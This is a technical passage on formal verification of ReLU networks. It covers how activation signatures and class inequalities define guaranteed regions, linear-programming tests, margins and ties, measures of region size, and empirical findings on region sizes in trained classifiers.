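In the toy network with classes A and B, inputs with the same activation signature as (2, −1) score 2(x₁ − x₂) for A and 3 for B, so the network predicts A when x₁ − x₂ > 1.5. This condition makes N₁'s own inequality, x₁ − x₂ > 0, redundant. The guaranteed region is therefore x₁ − x₂ > 1.5 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, where the first inequality comes from the output condition and the second from the signature.

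Croce and Hein point out that the class inequalities are valid only together with the inequalities that define the activation region, because the formulas for the scores hold only inside that region. In the two-neuron network, the point (−1, −2) satisfies x₁ − x₂ > 0, but both neurons are off there and the scores tie at zero.

The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) uses the name "polyhedral decision subregions" for the parts into which the classes divide a linear region. The inputs that a network assigns to one class form a union of these subregions. In the two-neuron network, class 1 has two subregions, the lower half of the "on, on" region and the whole "on, off" region. The guarantee for (2, 1) covers only the first because the second, though adjacent, has a different signature.

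### Testing whether the signature is enough

If the decision boundary misses the activation region, the signature already implies the class and the extra inequalities are unnecessary. Linear programming can decide this. For each rival class s, maximise the rival's lead over c,

(v_s − v_c)·x + (a_s − a_c),

subject to the region's inequalities and any limits on the input. As before, the solver replaces strict inequalities with non-strict ones. The result has three possible readings:

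- If the maximum is negative, c beats s throughout the region.
- If the maximum is positive or has no upper limit, s beats c somewhere in the region, and the inequality for s must stay.
- If the maximum is exactly zero, s never beats c, but the two may tie.

Checking every rival takes K − 1 linear programs. The toy network at (1, 4) is an example with a negative maximum. Its signature there reduces to x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 3, and the scores are 0 for A and x₁ + x₂ for B. A's lead over B is therefore at most −3, so the signature alone guarantees class B.

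For the two-neuron network at (2, 1), the program maximises x₂ − x₁ over x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, which is unbounded. If both inputs must lie between 0 and 3, the maximum is 3, at (0, 3). That point is on the border of the region, where the first neuron is off. Moving slightly towards (2, 1) gives (0.2, 2.8), which has the right signature and belongs to class 2. A small enough step towards x₀ always gives such a point, because x₀ satisfies all the strict inequalities and the rival class still scores higher after the step.

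In the four-neuron network of Gopinath and colleagues, class 2's lead in the wedge x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 is x₂ − x₁. The linear program gives a maximum of zero, on the edge x₁ = x₂, which the strict inequality excludes. Class 1 therefore wins throughout the wedge, although the linear program alone doesn't show it.

One more linear program can resolve such a case. It finds the largest t, capped at 1, such that every neuron that should be on has a pre-activation of at least t, every neuron that should be off has a pre-activation of at most zero, and the rival's lead is at least zero. The region contains a tie exactly when this largest t is positive. A simpler option is to keep the class inequality whenever the rival's maximum lead is zero, since a redundant inequality doesn't change the region.

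Xu and colleagues use a related test. They reverse one inequality, keep the others, and use a linear programming solver to check whether any point satisfies them all. If none does, the original inequality is redundant. They note that the test misses redundancy when the list contains the same inequality twice. This happens in the wedge, where the class condition repeats the inequality x₁ − x₂ > 0.

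Gopinath and colleagues' algorithm first tests whether the signature implies the output condition. If it doesn't, the algorithm returns the signature joined with the condition and stops. They use Reluplex, a general verifier for ReLU networks, for this test, although the K − 1 linear programs are enough for a full signature. For the digit classifier in the previous section, the test takes nine linear programs, each with 784 variables, 1,200 inequalities from the neurons, and the limits on the pixels.

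*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same distinction between easy and hard cases. Within one activation region, the boundary between two classes is flat, and the difficulty of verification comes from the number of regions and how their pieces of boundary fit together.

The ACAS Xu networks, which each have five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, show how the effort grows when a proof has to cover many regions. Xu and colleagues tested three safety properties that restrict the ranking of the five scores over a given set of inputs. Their program moved from one activation region to the next and solved a few linear programs in each. For two of the properties, it identified every violating network in the first region it visited. For the third, it needed up to 10,000 regions to identify most of the violating networks.

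Checking one rival class at a time can also give a partial guarantee. In *Prophecy*, Gopinath and colleagues tried to prove that their pattern over a 32-neuron layer implies the digit 2, within a box around the training images that match it. The verifier Marabou proved that none of the digits 4 to 9 could outscore 2 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3, so the class was not guaranteed to be 2. The process took 20 minutes.

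### Ties

A tie matters because the network must still return a class, and software usually picks the first tied class in its list. Croce and Hein write the class inequalities with ≥, so an input with tied top scores belongs to the regions of both classes. Like Croce and colleagues, they assume that the starting input has a single top-scoring class. Xu and colleagues use >, which leaves tied inputs out of every class.

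The difference is usually confined to a thin boundary, but in the two-neuron network the scores tie throughout the "off, off" region, which is a quarter of the plane. The queries in *Prophecy* search for an input where a rival class scores strictly higher than c. No such input exists in that region, whichever class c is, so a verifier would accept both "class 1 wins" and "class 2 wins" as proved. Searching for a rival that scores at least as high as c prevents this.

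### Margins, probabilities and ranges

A stronger condition is that c must beat every rival by at least a margin m. The only change to the inequalities is that m replaces zero on the right-hand side:

(v_c − v_s)·x + (a_c − a_s) ≥ m.

With a margin of m = 0.5, the guaranteed region of the two-neuron network becomes x₂ > 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5. The starting input (2, 1) has a lead of 1, so it stays in the region for any margin up to 1. A positive margin rules out ties and leaves some room for rounding errors, but it also makes the region smaller.

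An engineer may instead require a softmax probability of at least p for class c. This holds exactly when the sum of e^(score of s − score of c) over all other classes s is at most (1 − p)/p. Inside an activation region, each term is the exponential of a linear function, which is convex. The sum is therefore convex too, so the inputs that keep it at or below (1 − p)/p form a convex set. Proposition 1 still applies, but the guaranteed region now has a curved side and is no longer a polytope.

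Testing whether a whole activation region meets the threshold is harder because it requires finding the maximum of that sum over the region. Xu and colleagues write that the sum's convexity guarantees finding the optimum, but this holds for minimising a convex function, and they maximise one. The maximum over a bounded polytope lies at a corner, and a solver that improves its answer step by step can stop at the wrong corner.

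Requiring a score margin avoids the problem. If the score of c exceeds every other class's score by at least ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)), the probability of c is at least p. With ten classes and p = 0.9, the required margin is ln 81, or about 4.4. The inequalities are linear again, though they exclude some inputs that meet the probability threshold.

For regression networks, which output a number instead of a class, the usual condition is a range. Inside an activation region the output is v·x + a for a single row v, so "the output lies between l and u" becomes two inequalities:

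l ≤ v·x + a ≤ u.

Suppose the two-neuron network predicts ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂). At (2, 1) the output is 1. Requiring the output to stay within 0.5 of that value gives the strip 0.5 ≤ x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1.5 within the positive quadrant. Conversely, to find the exact range of outputs over the region, we can solve one linear program for the minimum and one for the maximum. Xu and colleagues do this in every region that overlaps a chosen set of inputs, then combine the results into a range for the whole set.

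Some properties need no extra inequality. For example, whether the output rises or falls with a given input depends only on the sign of that input's coefficient in v, which is the same throughout the region.

### Conditions that are not convex

The requirement "any class except c" is useful when c would be a dangerous answer, such as "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close. It holds when at least one other class scores higher than c. Each of the K − 1 other classes gives a half-space where it scores higher than c, and the requirement holds on the union of these half-spaces, which is generally not convex.

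Suppose we add a third class, with a constant score of 1, to the two-neuron network and require that class 3 does not win. In the "on, on" region, this means x₁ > 1 or x₂ > 1, which gives an L-shaped set. The inputs (1.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.2) are both in this set, but their midpoint (0.7, 0.7) is not, because class 3 wins there by 1 to 0.7.

The set splits into two convex pieces:

- x₁ > 1 and x₂ > 0, where class 1 beats class 3
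- x₂ > 1 and x₁ > 0, where class 2 beats class 3

Each piece is a valid guaranteed region, so either can be used for an input that lies in both, such as (3, 2). Splitting by the winning class instead also gives convex pieces, but they are smaller. For example, the piece where class 1 wins requires x₁ > x₂ as well as x₁ > 1, so it excludes (1.5, 2), even though class 3 loses there too.

A non-convex output condition can still produce a convex region. In the "on, off" region, class 2's score is 0 and never exceeds class 3's, so the condition reduces to x₁ > 1.

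Testing whether the signature alone implies "any class except c" takes one linear program instead of K − 1. A counterexample is an input on which c scores higher than every rival, so all K − 1 inequalities must hold at once. The program therefore maximises c's smallest lead over any rival. If the maximum is negative, then at every point of the region some rival scores higher than c. In the three-class example, the maximum is 1, at the origin, so class 3 has the highest score on part of the "on, on" region and the split is necessary.

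The number of pieces depends on how many alternatives the condition allows. Joining convex conditions with "and" gives a convex region, but each "or" can add a piece. For example, "class c is among the top two" allows any one of the K − 1 other classes to score higher than c. With ten classes, this gives nine pieces, each with eight class inequalities. A starting input lies in all nine pieces if c has the highest score, and in exactly one if c comes second.

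## Measuring the region

The right measure of a guaranteed region depends on the question, and a region can be tiny by one measure and unlimited by another. The radius of the largest ball that fits in the region around the starting input measures how much that input can safely change. A box gives a readable range for each input variable. Support is the number of real inputs the region covers, and volume is its share of all possible inputs.

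Most of the examples below use the four-neuron network of Gopinath and colleagues. For the input (1, −3), the guaranteed region is the wedge defined by x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, where the network predicts class 1.

### The largest ball around the input

The slack of an inequality is how far its left-hand side can move before the inequality fails. For a neuron, the slack is the absolute value of its pre-activation at x₀, and for a class inequality, it is class c's score minus the rival's score.

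Changing the input by δ changes r·x + a by r·δ. Hölder's inequality limits the size of r·δ to the size of δ times the dual norm of r, and some δ always reaches that limit. The distance from x₀ to the boundary of the half-space is therefore the slack divided by the dual norm of r. Croce and colleagues prove this formula and take the minimum over all neurons to get the distance to the edge of the activation region. The dual norm depends on how one measures the change:

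| Size of a change | Divide the slack by |
|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | Square root of the sum of squared coefficients |
| Largest change to any one input (maximum norm) | Sum of the absolute coefficients |
| Sum of the absolute changes (1-norm) | Largest absolute coefficient |

At (1, −3), u has slack 4 and v has slack 2, and the coefficients of both are 1 or −1. The Euclidean distances to their boundaries are 4/√2 = 2.83 for u and 2/√2 = 1.41 for v. In the maximum norm they are 2 and 1. The inequalities for p, q and the class all have the same boundary line as u's, so they don't shrink the region further. The region's radius at (1, −3) is the distance to v's boundary, which is 1.41 in Euclidean distance and 1 in the maximum norm.

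Redundant inequalities can stay in the calculation because the region lies inside every half-space on the list, so no redundant boundary can be closer than the region's own edge. The calculation must skip inequalities whose coefficients are all zero, because they would make the formula divide by zero.

Radii in different norms are not comparable. If all 784 coefficients of an inequality have the same size, the Euclidean distance to its boundary is 28 times the maximum-norm distance. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a Euclidean radius of 1 then allows every pixel to change at once by only 0.036, about nine brightness levels out of 255.

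### When the radius understates the robustness

Class 1 wins everywhere within 2.83 of (1, −3), which is twice the radius. The nearest input where it stops winning is (−1, −1), where both scores are zero. Crossing the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 turns v on and leaves the region, but it doesn't change the class there.

Croce and colleagues compare the input's distance to the nearest neuron boundary with its distance to the nearest class boundary given by the frozen linear formula. If the class boundary is at least as close, the distance to it is exactly the size of the smallest change that alters the class, because the nearest point on that boundary lies inside the region, where the formula is correct. In the two-neuron network of the previous section, the input (2, 1) is 1 away from the nearest neuron boundary and 0.71 from the line x₁ = x₂, so the smallest change that alters its class has size 0.71.

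If a neuron boundary is closer than the frozen formula's class boundary, the distance to the neuron boundary is only a lower bound on the distance to a class change. The class may change before the input reaches the frozen formula's class boundary. In the four-neuron network, the input (5, −6) is 0.71 from v's boundary and 7.78 from the frozen formula's class boundary. Class 1 stops having the highest score at a distance of 7.48, because v is on at the nearest tie and the scores there follow a different formula.

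The paper's example input, (1, −1), lies on v's boundary and therefore has radius 0, although the network predicts class 1 everywhere within 1.31 of it. Lee and colleagues state that the radius is always 0 when more than one signature is compatible with an input. This is true for an input on a face of the region, but not when a neuron's pre-activation is zero everywhere near the input, as it is for p and q around (−2, 0). Both neurons can count as on or off there, but the activation region still extends 1.41 in every direction.

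A ball also doesn't show how lopsided the region is. From (1, −3), x₁ can rise by 2 or fall by almost 4, and x₂ can rise by 2 or fall without limit. Lee and colleagues measure single directions by binary search, running the network on a point further along and checking whether the signature is unchanged. If it is, every point in between is also in the region, because the region is convex.

The same check works for a whole 1-norm ball, which has only 2 × D corners in D dimensions. Lee and colleagues call the check intractable for the maximum norm, whose ball has 2ᴰ corners. The dual-norm formula gives the maximum-norm radius without checking corners, using one division per inequality.

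### The largest ball anywhere in the region

If the ball's centre can move away from x₀, the radius of the largest ball that fits measures the region rather than the input. The centre and the radius ρ are then the unknowns, and each inequality must hold at the centre with a slack of at least ρ times the dual norm of its coefficient vector r. These norms are constants, so a single linear program finds the largest ball.

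The wedge is unbounded and contains balls of every size, so measuring it requires limits on the inputs. If both inputs must lie between −4 and 4, the wedge becomes a triangle of area 16 with corners (0, 0), (−4, −4) and (4, −4). The largest Euclidean ball inside it has radius 1.66 and centre (0, −2.34). This radius is the same for every input in the region, including (1, −1), whose own radius is 0, so it can't support a claim about any particular input.

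It is more useful for comparing networks. In *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) examine these inner balls, which they call inspheres, along with other local properties. They find that different training methods produce completely different linear regions even when the networks are about equally accurate.

An ellipsoid can fit a stretched region better than a ball can. *John's Walk* (2018) gives a convex program for finding the largest ellipsoid inside a polytope. If all the axes must be equal, the program finds the largest ball. In the triangle, the largest ellipse has area 9.7 and the largest ball has area 8.6.

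### The largest box

A box is easier to read because it gives each input its own lower and upper limit. For the aircraft network ACAS Xu, one such range is "speed between 414 and 507". Gopinath and colleagues compute boxes for this purpose. They call them under-approximation boxes because the boxes lie inside the region, so the region's guarantee also holds within them.

The calculation uses two variables per input, a lower limit lⱼ and an upper limit hⱼ. On a box, r·x + a is largest at the corner where each input with a positive coefficient is at its upper limit and each input with a negative coefficient is at its lower limit. So the whole box satisfies r·x + a ≤ 0 exactly when that corner does. For inequalities in the other direction, the limits swap. *Largest Inscribed Rectangles in Geometric Convex Sets* (Behroozi, 2019) uses this rule to replace the constraints on all 2ᴰ corners with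 one constraint per inequality.

For the triangle, the rule turns x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 into h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0, and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 into l₁ − h₂ ≥ 0. The other constraints are the limits of −4 and 4. Many boxes satisfy these constraints, so choosing the largest requires a measure of size.

Gopinath and colleagues maximise the sum of the widths, which keeps the problem linear. In the triangle this gives −4 ≤ x₁ ≤ 4 and x₂ = −4, a flat box with no area. Lowering the top of the box by 1 reduces its height by 1 but increases its width by 2, so the sum is largest when the height is zero. The flat box doesn't contain (1, −3). The sum also depends on the units. Unless the inputs are rescaled first, widening the box by 1 along a distance that runs to 60,760 counts as much as widening it by 1 along an angle that runs from −3.14 to 3.14.

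Maximising the area instead gives −2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and −4 ≤ x₂ ≤ −2. This box has area 8, half that of the triangle, and contains (1, −3). Behroozi maximises the sum of the logarithms of the widths, which has the same solution as maximising the volume but is a convex problem that standard solvers handle well. A flat box has a width of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the solver avoids it. Changing the units of an input adds a constant to the sum, so the best box stays the same. Dingliwal and colleagues switched from the sum of widths to volume to compare regions.

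Another way to avoid flat boxes is to fix the proportions of the sides first and then maximise a single scale factor. *A Decentralized Event-Based Approach for Robust Model Predictive Control* (2018), a control engineering paper, does this with a linear program. It takes the proportions from the longest segments inside the region that pass through a chosen point parallel to each axis. Through (1, −3), these segments have lengths 6 and 3, and the largest box with sides in that ratio is again the one with area 8.

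Both boxes found for the triangle touch the line x₁ = x₂, where the classes tie, because solvers treat strict inequalities as non-strict. Requiring a small positive slack in those inequalities excludes the ties.

### Problems in the published boxes

Gopinath and colleagues print 20 boxes for ACAS Xu. At least as rounded in print, 18 of them have zero volume because one or more sides have zero width, and five of those have two such sides. The objective or the limits on each variable may be responsible. The program confines each variable to the range found among the dataset inputs that follow the pattern, so if all of those inputs have the same heading, the box can't include any other heading. If only one input follows the pattern, the box contains only that input, however large the region is.

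The printed code also lacks a constraint that keeps each lower limit below its upper limit. Suppose the region consists of all points with x₁ ≥ 0, x₃ ≥ 0 and |x₂| ≤ 1 − (x₁ + x₃)/4, and the data allow x₁ and x₃ to range from 0 to 4 and x₂ from −1 to 1. The sum of widths is then greatest when x₁ and x₃ take their full ranges and x₂ has a lower limit of 1 and an upper limit of −1. The negative width of x₂ subtracts 2 from the sum, but the other two widths add 8. No input satisfies these limits, so the guarantee is vacuously true.

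One ACAS Xu property in the paper has this form, possibly because of a misprint, with an angle that must be at least −0.314 and at most −3.14. A program should check that every lower limit is at most the upper limit, and it can also require the box to contain the starting input. In the triangle, requiring the box to contain (1, −3) changes the flat solution to −3 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3 and −4 ≤ x₂ ≤ −3, even with the sum of widths as the objective.

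### How much of the region a box can miss

Behroozi cites a theorem by Hadwiger that every convex body in d dimensions contains a box with at least 1/dᵈ of its volume. For the five inputs of ACAS Xu, this bound is 1/3,125. For 784 pixels, it is about 10⁻²²⁶⁹, which is too small to be useful.

Even this weak bound holds only if the box can be rotated, and a rotated box doesn't give separate limits for each input. For example, the strip 0 ≤ x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.1 has infinite area, but a box inside it with sides parallel to the axes has an area of at most 0.0025, because its two widths can add up to at most 0.1. A small box of this kind may therefore mean that the region is small or only that it runs diagonally.

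### Support in data

Gopinath and colleagues use a pattern's support in a dataset to estimate the probability that an input follows the pattern. One of their examples uses five inputs to the four-neuron network: (0, −1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (4, 3) and (1, −1). Two of them, (0, −1) and (1, −1), turn u on and v off, so the pattern has a support of two, or 40 percent. When the guarantee includes class inequalities, the count should include only inputs that also satisfy those inequalities.

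Counting the inputs that fall in the region takes one run of the network per input and works for regions of any shape. It is the right way to judge how often a guarantee will apply in use, provided the data resemble the inputs the network will receive. Held-out data are preferable if the training data were used to choose the pattern. If none of 10,000 held-out inputs fall in the region, the true share is unlikely to exceed about 0.03 percent, but the region may not be empty.

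Support does not measure distance. A hundred near-identical inputs give a support of 100, while a region that spans half the input space has no support if all the data lie in the other half. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual balls around reference images, with a maximum-norm radius of 0.2, contain no test images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A change of 0.2 to every pixel is plainly visible, but two people's handwriting differs by more than that.

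### Volume by sampling and by estimate

Computing the exact volume of a polytope is NP-hard, so in high dimensions researchers estimate it. The simplest method is to draw random points from the permitted inputs and count how many land in the region. The triangle occupies a quarter of the square from −4 to 4, so about 250 of 1,000 points should land in it, with a standard deviation of about 14.

*A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (2021) also measures a region by its share of the input set's volume. Its method for finding a network's steepest slope relies on at least one sample in every activation region, so its success depends on the smallest region's share. Hitting a region with share s takes 1/s samples on average. With 784 pixels, a box that spans half of each pixel's range has a share of about 10⁻²³⁶, so random sampling would in practice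 never find it.

Geng and colleagues instead estimate volume by picking a training input near the middle of the inputs that follow the pattern, measuring how far the region extends from it along each axis, and multiplying the extents. This is fast and works for regions that aren't convex, but the corners of the resulting box may lie outside the region. Starting from (1, −3) in the triangle, the extents are 6 and 3, which gives an estimated area of 18 for a region of area 16. The box contains (−3, −1), where the classes tie, so it can't serve as a guarantee. Geng and colleagues use the estimate only to compare patterns, and they warn that starting in a corner would bias it heavily.

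Their comparisons show that volume and support can change by very different amounts. For the digit 4, freeing some of the neurons in a pattern raised its coverage of test images from 75.24 to 97.45 percent, while the estimated volume grew by a factor of about a billion. In 784 dimensions, increasing each extent by only 2.7 percent produces that factor. Large volume ratios between image regions are therefore not very informative unless they are converted to a change per dimension.

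### Small support with unlimited extent

Gopinath and colleagues write that a region based on a full signature often has tiny support and may contain only the original input and perhaps a few others close to it. This is plausible if only real images are counted, but it can't be true of their digit classifier when all possible inputs are counted.

That network has 784 inputs and only ten neurons in its first hidden layer, so everything after that layer depends on the image only through ten weighted sums of its pixels. Every row of Vₖ and of the class inequalities is therefore a combination of the ten rows of W₁. If a change d to the image satisfies W₁d = 0, the ten sums stay the same, and so do all the pre-activations and scores in the network. Adding any multiple of d to x₀ then leaves the image in the same region with the same class.

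Ten equations in 784 unknowns leave at least 774 independent directions of this kind, so the guaranteed region is unbounded in at least 774 dimensions before the pixel limits apply. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses the same fact to count regions. For a given number of hyperplanes, its upper limit on the number of regions depends on how many of their directions are independent, not on the number of inputs.

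Limiting pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 bounds the region but leaves much of this freedom. Any 11 pixels that are neither fully black nor fully white can change together in some proportion that preserves all ten sums, until one of them reaches 0 or 1. The resulting images are unlikely to look like natural handwriting, so a dataset can contain none of them.

The argument guarantees free directions only when the first layer has fewer neurons than the network has inputs. Lee and colleagues' digit classifier has 784 inputs and 300 first-layer neurons, so it has at least 484 free directions. ACAS Xu has five inputs and 50 first-layer neurons, so the argument doesn't guarantee any.

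Neither a ball nor a box shows these free directions. The ball's radius depends only on the nearest boundary, which restricts a single weighted combination of the ten sums. A box lets each pixel vary independently, but the free directions require several pixels to change together, so the box can be as narrow as the one in the diagonal strip. For a network with a narrow first layer, a report should give the number of independent rows in W₁ alongside the radius, because the radius is a real limit in only that many dimensions.

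## How large the regions are in trained networks

Measurements on image classifiers confirm Gopinath and colleagues' remark that a full-signature region contains few real inputs besides the original. They also show that the nearest boundary is usually close to that input, even when the region extends far in other directions.

### Inputs per region

The 2019 paper by Gopinath and colleagues includes one count, for the aircraft network ACAS Xu. They recorded the states of the neurons in the first five of the network's six hidden layers (250 of 300 neurons) for 5,532 inputs and found 3,600 distinct patterns, or about 1.5 inputs per pattern. At least 1,668 of the patterns must have only one input, since otherwise the total would exceed 5,532. Fixing the sixth layer as well could split these groups further but not merge them.

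These inputs all follow one particular pattern at layer 5, so they are not a random sample. Their number equals the sum of 5,276 and 256, the counts the paper gives for two safety properties, so they probably come from the parts of the input space where those properties apply. The average over the full dataset of 384,221 inputs could be different.

Inputs in the same ACAS Xu region can also differ a lot in some dimensions and little in others. One of the boxes that the paper derives from these patterns covers distances to the other aircraft from 39,688 to 60,760 and own speeds from 491 to 1,176, but angles to the other aircraft only from 1.57 to 1.59 radians.

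For the digit classifier, which has ten layers of ten neurons, the paper lists one pattern that fixes all 100 neurons and has a support of 1. Another pattern, which leaves only the last layer free, has a support of 10.

He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, made this kind of count for many image classifiers. They define the redundancy ratio of n inputs as (n − m)/n, where m is the number of activation regions that contain at least one of the inputs. A ratio of 0 means that every input has a region to itself. For example, the five inputs (0, −1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (4, 3) and (1, −1) fall in four regions of the four-neuron network, because (0, −1) and (1, −1) have the same signature. Their redundancy ratio is 1/5. (The paper's conclusion describes the ratio as the share of inputs that have the same signature as another input, but that share would be 2/5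 here.)

He and colleagues trained fully connected networks and five convolutional networks on the MNIST digits, and four more convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Except in very narrow networks, the ratio was almost 0 throughout, meaning that nearly every training image was alone in its region.

The ACAS Xu sample has a much higher ratio, 0.35. The number of input dimensions probably explains much of the difference. In five dimensions, 384,221 inputs are as dense as a grid with 13 values per dimension, but in 784 dimensions, 60,000 images are far too few for a grid with even two.

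We can use the ratio r on test images to estimate how often a guarantee would apply to a new input. When r is small, most shared regions contain exactly two images, so a fraction of about 2r of the images share a region with another image. A new image from the same source has about the same chance of falling in a region that already contains a test image. With r close to 0, guaranteed regions for all 10,000 MNIST test images would still cover almost no new digits.

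Yet images in the same class have similar signatures. He et al. classified digits by comparing signatures alone, giving each image the most common label among the images with the nearest signatures. Accuracy ranged from 98.59 to 99.49 percent across the five convolutional networks. An image's nearest neighbours in signature therefore usually share its label but lie in other regions, which suggests that a full signature constrains an input much more than its class requires.

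### The effect of width, training and depth

To study width, He and colleagues trained 115 networks with one hidden layer on MNIST. The narrowest had ratios near 1, and the ratio fell to almost 0 as the layer grew wider. Narrow layers have high ratios because they have few possible signatures. Ten hidden neurons allow at most 1,024, so the ratio for 60,000 training images can't be below 0.98. The layer needs at least 16 neurons for every image to have its own signature.

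They also trained 200 networks with five hidden layers on CIFAR-10. Even the narrowest networks had low ratios, about 0.1 on the training images and 0.04 on the test images, and both also fell to almost 0 as width increased. The test set is smaller, so there are fewer chances for two images to coincide.

Longer training also lowers the ratio, according to experiments with 810 models. But an untrained network on MNIST already has a ratio of almost 0, so if both findings hold, the ratio must rise early in training before it falls. He and colleagues explain that random weights can divide the input space into regions small enough to separate the images, although the resulting signatures carry little information about the class.

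Networks trained on more data had fewer images in each region, even when only test images were counted. He et al. suggest that a larger training set makes the network divide the input space more finely, and that this outweighs the effect of the additional images. Weight decay, gradient clipping and batch normalisation, which are common ways to steady or restrain training, had smaller effects than width, training time or the amount of data.

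The early layers do most of the separating. In a CIFAR-10 network with five hidden layers of 40 neurons, the first layer's states alone gave a ratio of almost 0. Freeing every neuron in the other four layers would therefore leave nearly every image alone. Single layers further in had higher ratios, which fits with the high support of some layer patterns. (A 2026 result on logical interpolation also suggests that fixing all neurons at the start need not make the final guarantee less general.)

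He et al. found a ratio above 0.8 for random inputs and concluded that regions far from the data are larger. They drew these inputs from a ball of radius 1 around the all-black image, which they considered comparable in scale to real images with pixels between 0 and 1. But an image with a single white pixel is already at distance 1 from all-black, so the random inputs are much closer together than real digits. This alone could make many of them share regions.

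They also measured each region's length along a random direction, a measure that doesn't depend on how many inputs fall inside. Regions containing real digits tended to be shorter than regions containing random inputs. This is better evidence for their conclusion, though the random inputs represent only a small part of the space outside the data.

### Distance to the nearest boundary

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, prove a lower bound on the average distance from an input to the nearest region boundary. For a ReLU network with N hidden neurons and an input drawn evenly from the unit cube, the bound has the form

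average distance ≥ c / (G · B · N).

G is an upper limit on the average size of a neuron's gradient with respect to the input, B is the highest probability density of any bias, and c is a positive constant. The proof idea, with rough constants filled in, is as follows:

1. Each neuron contributes a surface on which its pre-activation is zero. Averaged over the random weights and biases, the total area of these surfaces per unit of volume is at most 2GBN.
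2. The inputs within a distance ε of a surface form a layer of thickness 2ε around it. Together, these layers take up at most about 4εGBN of the volume.
3. If ε = 1/(8GBN), the layers take up at most half of the volume. The inputs in the other half are at least ε from every surface, so the average distance is at least ε/2.

The theorem covers fully connected networks with one output whose weights and biases are random and have a probability density. The bound also requires the weights to be independent of the biases and the average gradients to be bounded. Random initial weights can meet these conditions. Hanin and Rolnick think it is reasonable to expect a density during training too. Independence is doubtful, however, because training fits the weights and biases to the same data. Hanin and Rolnick say the theory suggests how trained networks behave but does not prove it.

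The bound also can't show that regions are small, because it is only a lower limit on the average distance. It is very loose in their experiments: the biases start with a standard deviation of 0.001, so B is about 400, and the rough constants above give a distance thousands of times smaller than the measured one. They also prove that, for ReLU networks with random initial weights, the total boundary area grows at least in proportion to N.

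Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected digit classifiers to a test accuracy of 95 to 98 percent and measured the distance to the nearest region boundary from 10,000 random points. Each pixel in these points had the same mean and variance as in the MNIST training images. Throughout training, the average distance stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of neurons. Real training and test images gave similar results.

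For a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, this range is 0.002 to 0.008. If pixels run from 0 to 1 in 256 brightness levels, changing one pixel by one level moves the image by 1/255, or about 0.004. Once N exceeds about 380, the top of the range, 1.5/N, is smaller than that, so a ball of average radius around an 8-bit image contains no other 8-bit image.

The region is much larger than the ball, because a first layer of 64 neurons leaves at least 720 free directions among the 784 input dimensions. The distances vary by many orders of magnitude from point to point, so the average is a poor estimate of the distance for a particular image.

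Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions along lines through the origin and a training image. Before training, the number of regions on a line was close to N. It fell slightly early in training and then recovered, while the distance to the nearest boundary rose and then fell. They tentatively suggest that the network first learns general patterns, which allows large regions, and then fits individual examples, which requires smaller ones. The early growth in region size would also explain the initial rise in the redundancy ratio that He and colleagues' findings imply.

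### Why more neurons make smaller regions

A full signature fixes every neuron's state, so adding a neuron can split regions but never merge them. The distance to the nearest boundary is the smallest of N distances, one per neuron. If those distances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest would average 1/(N + 1), which is close to what Hanin and Rolnick measured.

The chance that two images share a region falls much faster, because they share one only if no neuron separates them. If each neuron independently separates a random pair of images with probability 0.1, the chance that the pair shares a region is 0.9 to the power N, where N is the number of neurons. The table combines this calculation with the measured range of distances.

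| Hidden neurons | Average distance to the nearest boundary | Chance that two images share a region | Expected pairs sharing a region among 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.008 to 0.03 | 0.005 | 9.3 million |
| 100 | 0.004 to 0.015 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 48,000 |
| 200 | 0.002 to 0.0075 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 |
| 400 | 0.001 to 0.004 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | almost none |

Doubling the number of neurons halves the distance but squares the chance that two images share a region. Real neurons are not independent, and some never separate images. A 2019 study by Kumar and co-authors, cited by He and colleagues, found that a large proportion of the ReLU units in a trained network were always on or always off for the training images. Counting every neuron therefore overstates how many separate images, and the sharing figures only illustrate the trend.

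Small regions also increase the computation needed for proofs. The 3,600 ACAS Xu patterns took about a minute each to prove, or about 60 hours of computation for 5,532 inputs, although the proofs can run in parallel.

Extra neurons can also widen the gap between the guaranteed radius and the true one. For the input (1, −3) in the four-neuron network, the guaranteed radius is 1.41 and the true radius is 2.83. Adding a fifth neuron to the first layer, with pre-activation x₁ + x₂ + 1.9 and outgoing weights of zero, would leave the network's scores unchanged. At (1, −3) its pre-activation is −0.1, so its boundary is only 0.07 away. Because the signature would include this neuron's state, the guaranteed radius would fall to 0.07, even though the true radius would still be 2.83.

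### Leaving the region in large image networks

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) reports a test on ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet, three networks that classify photographs. For each network, 18 linear programs used the linear formula that holds in an image's activation region. Each program looked for the smallest total pixel change that should put a chosen target class ahead of a source class by 0.1, keeping each pixel within its permitted range.

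All 54 changes that the formula proposed left the image's original region because at least one ReLU or pooling unit changed state, so none was a counterexample for that region. The formula predicted that each change would switch the network to the target class, but the real network never switched to it.

The result gives little information about how small the regions are, because the changes were large enough that even a fairly large region could exclude the changed images. In every case, at least one pixel value moved as far as its limits allowed. In the one surviving example, the values changed by 128 in total and by at most 4.10 each, so at least 32 values must have changed. The full range from black to white is about 4.4 on this scale.

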